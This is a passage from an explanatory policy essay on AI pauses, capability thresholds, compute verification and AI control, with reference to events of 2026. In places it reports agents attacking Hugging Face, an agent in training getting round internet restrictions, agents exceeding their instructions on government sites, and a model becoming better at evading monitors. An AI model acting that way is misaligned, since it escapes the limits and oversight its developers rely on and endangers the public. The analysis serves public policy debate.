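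OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of it dates from 2023, and models are approaching or reaching the thresholds it describes. The new version may well be more precise, but a company that revises its rules just as its models reach the thresholds can also make those rules easier to meet.

There is already disagreement about whether AI has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe it had doubled the pace. In November METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though it still thought the risk from them was low. After reading METR's study and Anthropic's policy,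 Cotra thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had been crossed.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate helps explain how people can disagree. Suppose the test is whether AI has doubled the speed of research, and 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. If the total acceleration is 2, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, just short of doubling. If the total is 3, AI's factor is 2.6, and if the total is 1.3, it is only about 1.2. METR would not have been surprised by any of these totals, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed such a line.

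McCandlish promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security. Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige the company to stop. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Passing a threshold between two assessments

A threshold protects people only if the company notices when a model reaches it. Suppose a company assesses its models every six months and finds that its best model is nine months of progress short of a dangerous level. At the usual pace, the company can safely wait until the next assessment. If progress doubles in speed, a new model will reach that level after four and a half months, and the company may use it for six weeks before anyone assesses it. If the pace triples, those six weeks become three months.

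Anthropic's recent assessments have had gaps like this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the Risk Report of 14 August covered the period up to 15 July. METR's review was published on 5 November, 16 weeks after that period ended. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, known to METR as Model 3 and Model 4. If progress were twice as fast as before, 16 weeks would bring as much of it as more than seven months used to.

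The same thing had happened in the spring. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, covered the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. But in an April test, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model had sped up training code by a factor of about 52, compared with about three for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Even a careful review of the older model could provide little evidence about the newer one, which Anthropic was already using internally.

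People outside the companies are even further behind. The index gives an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 times without the newest internal models and 1.9 times with them. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos. A policy based on released models would therefore take effect late, even if its thresholds were sensible.

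Google tries to solve this by setting alert thresholds below its most serious capability levels. These should warn staff if a model might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or lower the thresholds. It requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and considers another before releasing a later version if new abilities could undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable. Lighter checks during development help it decide whether to repeat the full assessment. Because full assessments are tied to external release, a model used only internally could get less scrutiny, even though Google's own researchers may give it the most sensitive work.

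Wider safety margins would help, but a company that stops nine months before an expected danger will sometimes stop because of a model that would have been harmless, and investors and rivals will notice the delay. Wider margins also make control more like a pause, because the company has to hold back before its safeguards have failed.

Another option is to schedule assessments by how much a model has changed rather than by the calendar. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If they did this thoroughly, somebody would examine a model before it got far past a threshold. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases of this kind.

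More frequent assessments also depend on tests that can still distinguish between models. METR reported in November that models were becoming harder to distinguish. A post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared scale for measuring AI capability. Developers can calculate it throughout training, so it could give early warning between full assessments. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the company calculated them on its internal code. At the first threshold on the shared scale, OpenAI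 wants safety requirements to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

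## How a pause would be triggered, verified and ended

A pause would delay the need to control future models, but it needs its own safeguards. Governments or companies would have to decide when to start it and what to stop, check that everyone complies, respond to those who don't, and agree on when to resume. Pause advocates demand that control work against very capable agents, so it is fair to ask whether a pause would work against determined cheats.

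Three proposals cover most of the options. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. More than two dozen university researchers propose building a "hardwired pause" into the chips that AI runs on, and two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, outlines a US law.

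| | Draft agreement (November 2025) | Hardwired pause (October 2026) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | When the US and China agree | When the US and China agree | When it becomes law |
| Halts | Large training runs and some AI research | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Advanced AI development for a time, superintelligence permanently |
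| Who checks | Inspectors and each country's intelligence services | The participating states, largely through the chip supply chain | A new federal department |
| Response to violations | Sanctions, then efforts to disrupt the project | The other side may resume training | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Ends | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly after decades | After about ten years | When a regulator has rules and a review process (the ban stays) |

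### Deciding when to start

All three would start as soon as there was enough political support, rather than after a model failed a test. This avoids relying on capability tests but means stopping before anyone has shown that the next model would be dangerous.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer a trigger based on thresholds that governments set in advance for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a model passed one, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is closer to pacing than to a pause, but a pause could use the same trigger. The trigger would impose little burden if the danger never came, which suits Fist and colleagues because they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

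A late trigger also makes cheating easier. *AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post, points out that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so getting from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than getting from 60% to 80%. If everyone stops at 80%, a violator can cover the remaining 20% quickly.

Scher and colleagues give another reason to stop early. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of AI research, limits on training are not enough. Governments would also have to control inference (running already-trained models), which would be much more invasive. They wrote this a year before METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. The simplest kind of pause, which limits only training, may therefore already be too late.

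Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI and wrote a risk assessment for the US government, expect a disaster to trigger a pause. They told Liron Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that President Trump and President Xi might negotiate directly after an AI incident with a large death toll. Their example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They may be right about the politics, but a pause that starts this way would come too late to prevent that disaster, and it would depend on governments still being able to respond.

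Governments could at least agree to watch for smaller incidents together. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that the United States will propose an AI incident warning system with China.

### Limits on training and research

The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Those limits are low enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models like it.

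The agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 could complete a secret run at the lower limit in a week, but one at the upper limit would take about two years.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The limits can differ by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. Critics can call that choice arbitrary, but the capability thresholds in companies' own policies also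 rest largely on judgement.

Limiting the size of training runs would not stop models from improving, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. The agreement therefore also restricts research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and they would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

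One argument is that governments could check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument was more convincing before AI agents could do much of the research. An agent running on permitted chips could look for better algorithms, and inspectors would have no researcher to interview.

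### How a fixed limit erodes

Better algorithms are a serious problem for any pause that relies on limiting computing power. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could do three times as much effective training after one year and 243 times as much (3⁵) after five.

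| Years into the pause | Effective training that a fixed cap permits | Cap that would hold it constant (FLOP) | Chips needed to repeat a run that took 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 10²⁴ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ | 11,000 |
| 5 | 243× | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 400 |
| 10 | 59,049× | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |

The last column assumes the training run takes as long as it did originally. William Fithian, one of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, says that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months, so the column gives a rough idea of how many chips a violator would need to match Astra. Training a much better model would take more. By the fifth year, to hold effective training constant, a government would have to set the cap below the level at which the draft agreement requires any monitoring.

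These numbers depend heavily on the estimated rate of efficiency growth. The five-year figure would be 32 instead of 243 if efficiency only doubled each year, and it would be 3,125 if efficiency rose fivefold each year. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

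The estimate also predates most of the help that AI now gives researchers. If that help doubled the pace of efficiency gains, computing needs would fall ninefold each year, and the 243-fold reduction would take two and a half years. But past gains came from researchers who could test ideas on large numbers of chips, and a pause would take those chips away. Progress would probably slow as a result, though nobody can say by how much.

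Governments could respond by lowering the cap every year. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be necessary to keep covering dangerous models, but a lower cap is harder to enforce because violators can use smaller sites. Scher and colleagues hope their restrictions on research would slow the erosion. They warn that without these restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous.

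### Building the pause into the chips

The hardwired pause would instead remove the hardware that a violator would use. Chip factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. These would run finished models quickly but restrict some of the operations that training requires, making even large numbers of them impractical for training. Their makers could also set them up to run only models that had passed safety standards.

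Such chips already exist in a simple form. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, made by the Toronto company Taalas, which has one small language model etched into its circuits. It cannot run any other model, but it has memory for adapters, small add-ons that modify the model's behaviour, so an approved model on such a chip would not be completely fixed. Customers have had little reason to buy chips like this while companies replace their best models every few months, but a pause would remove that drawback.

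The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and it relies on a single German company for their mirrors. In the newspaper Mint, Fithian and his colleagues Barry Eichengreen and Wesley Holliday write that each machine fills containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. A secret supply chain would be very hard to build. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* adds that some of the same factories make phone chips, so inspectors would have to make sure those factories weren't also making AI chips.

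The millions of existing chips are harder to deal with. Governments would have to find and register most of them, check that nobody used them for training, and phase them out as inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of equipment normally reports the purchase to reduce its taxes.

Once the old chips were gone, a country that abandoned the pause could not immediately resume training. The draft agreement lacks this protection because it leaves training-capable chips in monitored data centers, where a government that expelled the inspectors could use them at once. Scher and colleagues note that rebuilding would take a decade or more if countries dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, but they chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, which the hardwired pause would also allow.

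Eichengreen and his co-authors think their pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, two chips could match the Astra run by the tenth year, and no chip census would be thorough enough to rule out missing two. A pause of ten years is therefore plausible only if research slows a great deal.

### Who checks, and what they could miss

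The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verification of a pause into three tasks: tracking new chips, checking what registered chips are being used for, and finding unregistered chips.

Tracking new chips is easiest because so few companies make them. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds it considerably easier than tracking chips already sold.

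Checking registered chips is partly possible now. Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. Proving what the chips are calculating is harder. An operator could log all its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample of it on computers that both sides trusted. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

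Engineers could also slow the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions but would not be useful in a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that most of their methods need years of research before they can be used. They hoped engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But as of July 2026, hardware enforcement methods were still largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026).

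A pause has a simple fallback that control lacks while the agents are working. If inspectors cannot tell what a data center is doing, they can have its power cut and check that it stays off. Without power, the chips cannot train any model, however capable it would have been.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at the third job, finding unregistered chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. In one analysis, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

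Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

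How much this matters depends on what the pause prohibits. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft agreement's upper limit in little more than a day. To match Astra with a tenth of the chips, it would need at least 40 to 60 months at today's efficiency. But if it started two years into the pause, and efficiency had tripled each year, it would need only four to seven months. Governments could therefore be fairly confident at first that nobody was secretly overtaking the frontier. They could be much less confident of that after a few years, or that nobody was committing smaller violations.

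### China and the temptation to cheat

Inspections can reveal a secret violation but cannot stop a country from openly leaving the agreement. To prevent that, Scher and colleagues rely first on export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could use "other means at their disposal", which they compare with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. This seems to allow military force, but using force could start a war, so the threat might not be credible.

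Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that the United States and China would keep to an agreement because they would be in a repeated game. A country that cheated would gain for a while but lose more later if the agreement collapsed and its rival resumed training. This kind of deterrent has worked reasonably well for nuclear weapons. It works less well for superintelligence if the first country to build it gains a permanent advantage, because its rival could not then retaliate.

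The military balance is more favourable to a pause in one respect. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which would make it very hard for China to secretly overtake the frontier. But Chinese leaders might refuse for the same reason, since a pause would keep them in second place. Scher and colleagues think the United States would lose its lead in a pause, so each side could think the other was getting the better deal.

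A pause does not yet have political support. Neither government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, and the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed the risks in September and said the country had to stay ahead of China. The Harris brothers say a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the United States lacks the technology to confirm that China had stopped. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also fairly pessimistic about international restraint, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

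Supporters of a pause can prepare for such a change. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages, as countries have done with arms control. Fist and colleagues want the government to fund verification technology now, so that countries that distrust each other could make a deal later. These steps would be useful even without a pause, because better verification could support agreed rules for how companies monitor and contain their agents.

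### What the United States could do alone

A unilateral American pause would be easier to start, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it might buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even if China joined, they expected the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years unless the agreement covered everyone.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple way to enforce a temporary pause. The government could require AI companies to spend all their computing power on running models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, sees this as a stopgap until there are rules under which training could resume. Its plan *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a temporary pause by the United States and China together. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group was not opposed to growth, but that people who want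 to benefit from it need to avoid the risks.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. The act would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, because a domestic ban cannot stop development abroad.

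The sponsors have described their proposed ban inconsistently. Their summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary's broader wording could plausibly apply to models already in use, which would make the ban a recall as well as a pause. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, which is closer to the sponsors' main concern but much harder to test for.

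The bill had not become law by early December 2026. When the sponsors introduced it on 23 September, Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Several employees of leading AI companies supported it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

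### Surveillance and lost benefits

Critics of a pause worry about the power governments would need to enforce it. At a New York conference in November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing it would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

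Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that registers chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would limit abuse. They also think the alternative is worse, because even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give a handful of people more power than any government has today.

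Hodak's objection is stronger the smaller the runs a government wants to prevent. Stopping Astra-scale runs means inspecting a limited number of enormous buildings, which is intrusive for their owners but hardly noticeable to anyone else. To stop a 400-chip run, governments would have to look inside ordinary offices and warehouses. If algorithms kept improving, they would eventually have to monitor people's own computers, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable. A pause could therefore begin with fairly modest surveillance and later require much more, or else become unenforceable.

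A pause would also delay whatever benefits better models might bring. Hendrycks would limit this loss by exempting narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-prediction model, and by letting companies keep selling access to existing models, which they could make more reliable and secure during the pause. He also argued that frontier companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, because most of their revenue comes from coding. That weakens the claim that a pause would hold back medicine, though general models might still help medical researchers in ways no healthcare team had planned.

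The immediate cost to the companies might be fairly small. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that their growth would not slow materially, since they could keep serving customers. Investors were more worried, and Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% in one day in September after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development.

The hardwired pause proposal includes "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared, open research. According to the proposal, a pause could also turn today's leading developers into monopolists, because nobody could train a rival model. Regulators would have to stop them from exploiting that position.

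### What would let development resume

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success in solving problems, experts agree on which methods work for superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They also suggest a single, globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They leave the details open. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

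These conditions are hard to meet during a pause. Researchers who want to show that a method works on more capable models eventually have to train some, which the agreement forbids. They could learn a lot from existing models, and a method that works for clear theoretical reasons might need less testing. But some uncertainty would remain, and somebody would have to decide to train more capable models despite it. The monitored global project may be the most realistic way to do this, because it could train slightly more capable models under strict supervision. It would also need its own monitors and barriers, so the pause would end with an attempt at engineered control.

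*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the opposite concern, that a pause might never end. It estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed or predictable end. Institutions created to enforce a pause and companies that profit from having no new competitors could both have reasons to continue it. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the temporary part of the pause could also continue because the new regulator was slow to write its rules.

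The hardwired pause has the clearest time limit, but its planned end date isn't guaranteed. Factories would have to start making training-capable chips again, and the countries involved would have to agree on who could buy them. If they failed to agree, training might restart as a race. Deciding early how to resume would reduce that danger and give both sides a better reason to join.

### The agents that keep running

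All these proposals let people continue using at least some existing models, so existing agents could still cause harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. A pause that began on 1 July would not have prevented the attack unless it had also stopped OpenAI from testing those models.

A pause on training might increase the number of agents. If companies could use their computing power only for inference, they would have far more of it for running agents, and inference-only chips could make each agent cheaper to run. With more agents running, safeguards would have to improve even if the models did not. Agents could also become more capable without new training, through better tools, more time for each task or the discoveries of other agents.

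But control would be easier in that developers would not have to prepare for a more capable model every few months. A barrier that had withstood thousands of staged attacks by the best existing model would therefore remain well tested for longer. Researchers would also have time to find the gaps that the model could exploit and to study how groups of its copies behave.

Researchers could also improve the monitors, if the rules allowed it. The draft agreement would permit new monitoring models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ FLOP, though the larger of these would need approval. Under the hardwired pause, researchers would need access to the old chips or to a scientific preserve to train a monitor. Otherwise they would have to use existing models.

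## Whether control delays a pause or helps bring one about

A pause would give researchers time to improve monitors and barriers. It is less clear whether better ones would make a pause more likely. They might make a pause look unnecessary, or supply the evidence that persuades people to stop.

### How safeguards can lead to more scaling

In the earlier example, a barrier and a monitor let through 0.2 breaches a month, and a third, independent layer cut that to 0.02. Suppose the company would have accepted 0.2. It can keep the extra safety, or it can run ten times as many agents and return to 0.2. If it also moves to a more capable model, each breach can do more harm, and the company may end up with more risk than before it added the third layer. The layer still works as intended, but the company has used the added safety to take more risk, which economists call risk compensation.

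A company that keeps the extra safety will probably grow more slowly than a rival that doesn't, so competition pushes both to give up that safety for faster growth. Holding back may also put a company further behind as AI takes over more of the research. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI stops for a month today, its rivals get about a month ahead. If a rival had AI that could do all of its research, it could gain several months in the same time, and its lead would keep growing.

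Safety work can also make building dangerous AI look respectable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing". Shapira accepts that the company's staff are sincerely worried about alignment, but he objects that when such people build AI anyway, everyone else feels entitled to build it too.

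Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, goes further. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, an interview with Shapira, he supports a pause and would also halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He fears extinction less than he fears a few companies holding enormous power. He is objecting to alignment research, but control that made powerful agents dependable enough to sell would presumably also add to those companies' power.

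The harm from this substitution depends on what companies would have done without the safeguards. Control prevents a pause if they would have stopped, but makes scaling safer if they would have scaled anyway. None of the leading companies paused after the 2023 open letter, when they had hardly any safeguards against misaligned agents, so a lack of safeguards alone does not seem to stop them.

### How safeguards can lead to a stop

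Monitoring also produces evidence of misbehaviour, and companies find it harder to ignore an incident in their own logs than an argument about future models. *Axios* (2026) reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from the previous months, many of them still secret. Without records of what agents did, the companies would have known about far fewer of these incidents.

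However, the attack on Hugging Face, which changed most minds, is an awkward example because OpenAI's monitors were off at the time. People learned from control failing, which is a damaging way to learn and works only if the failure is survivable.

Control can also make a pause more productive, because researchers need capable models to study and to help with the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI suspended much of its research in August, it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first. Without environments it trusted, OpenAI would have had to stop that work too.

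Safeguards could serve as the condition for ending a pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause suggests that the United States and China agree on a red line that would start one and green lines that would end it. The green lines would specify which control schemes both governments required. Companies would then have a strong reason to develop control, since they would need it to resume training.

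Good safeguards also take computing power and time, so they slow a company down even if it never declares a pause. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a fixed supply of chips can run about a sixth fewer agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of alignment delay its releases. These delays count against the worry that control will substitute for a pause, but only until someone develops a monitor that needs less computing power.

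The reverse of the substitution worry is that campaigning for a pause weakens control. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes telling every company to stop, and every worried employee to quit, whatever their rivals do. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that people will then depend on the companies having staff who care about alignment. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thezvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks that people who resign and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. The two disagree more about how likely a global pause is than about control.

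### OpenAI's three stops

Companies stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of both views.

| Announced (2026) | What stopped | What prompted it | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | OpenAI released Astra in September |
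| Late September | All training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent's unauthorised internet access during training | Until OpenAI had fixed the gap and tested the fix | OpenAI abandoned that model's training |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI set no date | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | Higher internal standards | At least six weeks | Pretraining is due to start in January |

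In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments, stage attacks on them and extend its monitoring. The largest run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued, so that OpenAI could first see how those models behaved. China's Cailian Press called the announcement the latest fashion in showing off how powerful one's models are. It also worked out that the two weeks must have begun by early August, so most or all of the pause was over before the public heard of it.

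Meeting the new security standards still imposed significant costs and delays on OpenAI's frontier research, according to Help Net Security. But the outcome largely fit the worry about substitution, because OpenAI improved its safeguards and then released a more capable model. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had told the company before the release that they could not tell whether Astra was safe.

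The September pause is the clearest case of control leading to a stop. On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions that should have kept it off the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Because OpenAI had written that assumption down, the failure was obvious. OpenAI stopped the run, then all comparable work, and decided never to resume training that model.

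Monitoring had raised an alert, as the safety case also assumed it would. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts allows 30 minutes. The damage was slight, but a safeguard that depends on people deciding to stop was slow again.

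This halt was OpenAI's second in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It came hours after the company disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. That amounts to a policy of repeated conditional pauses, with the company judging when each should start and end. OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other companies held themselves to similar standards.

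A few days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Someone who fully trusted control could have argued for releasing the model anyway, with stronger barriers and more monitoring. OpenAI did not accept control as a substitute for alignment in that case, which counts against the substitution worry.

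The delay was short, though. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, after OpenAI had fixed enough to meet its own standards. In some tests the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read only reasoning, so one of OpenAI's ways of checking the model had become weaker.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others.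 It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The delay went further than Anthropic's position in June, when it said it would slow down only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

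Six weeks looks smaller next to the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a year with six weeks lost completely still produces about 1.8 times as much progress as a full year at the old pace (46/52 × 2). The actual loss will be smaller because Anthropic's other research continues.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides when the safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The commentary concedes that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October about one of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

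Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy it. If investors did not expect a short delay to cost much, that would weaken one of the main excuses for not slowing down.

### Amodei's case for pacing

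Amodei used to reject slowing down as well as stopping. In an earlier essay he called both "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones held back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of agents as misaligned as those involved, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asked every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

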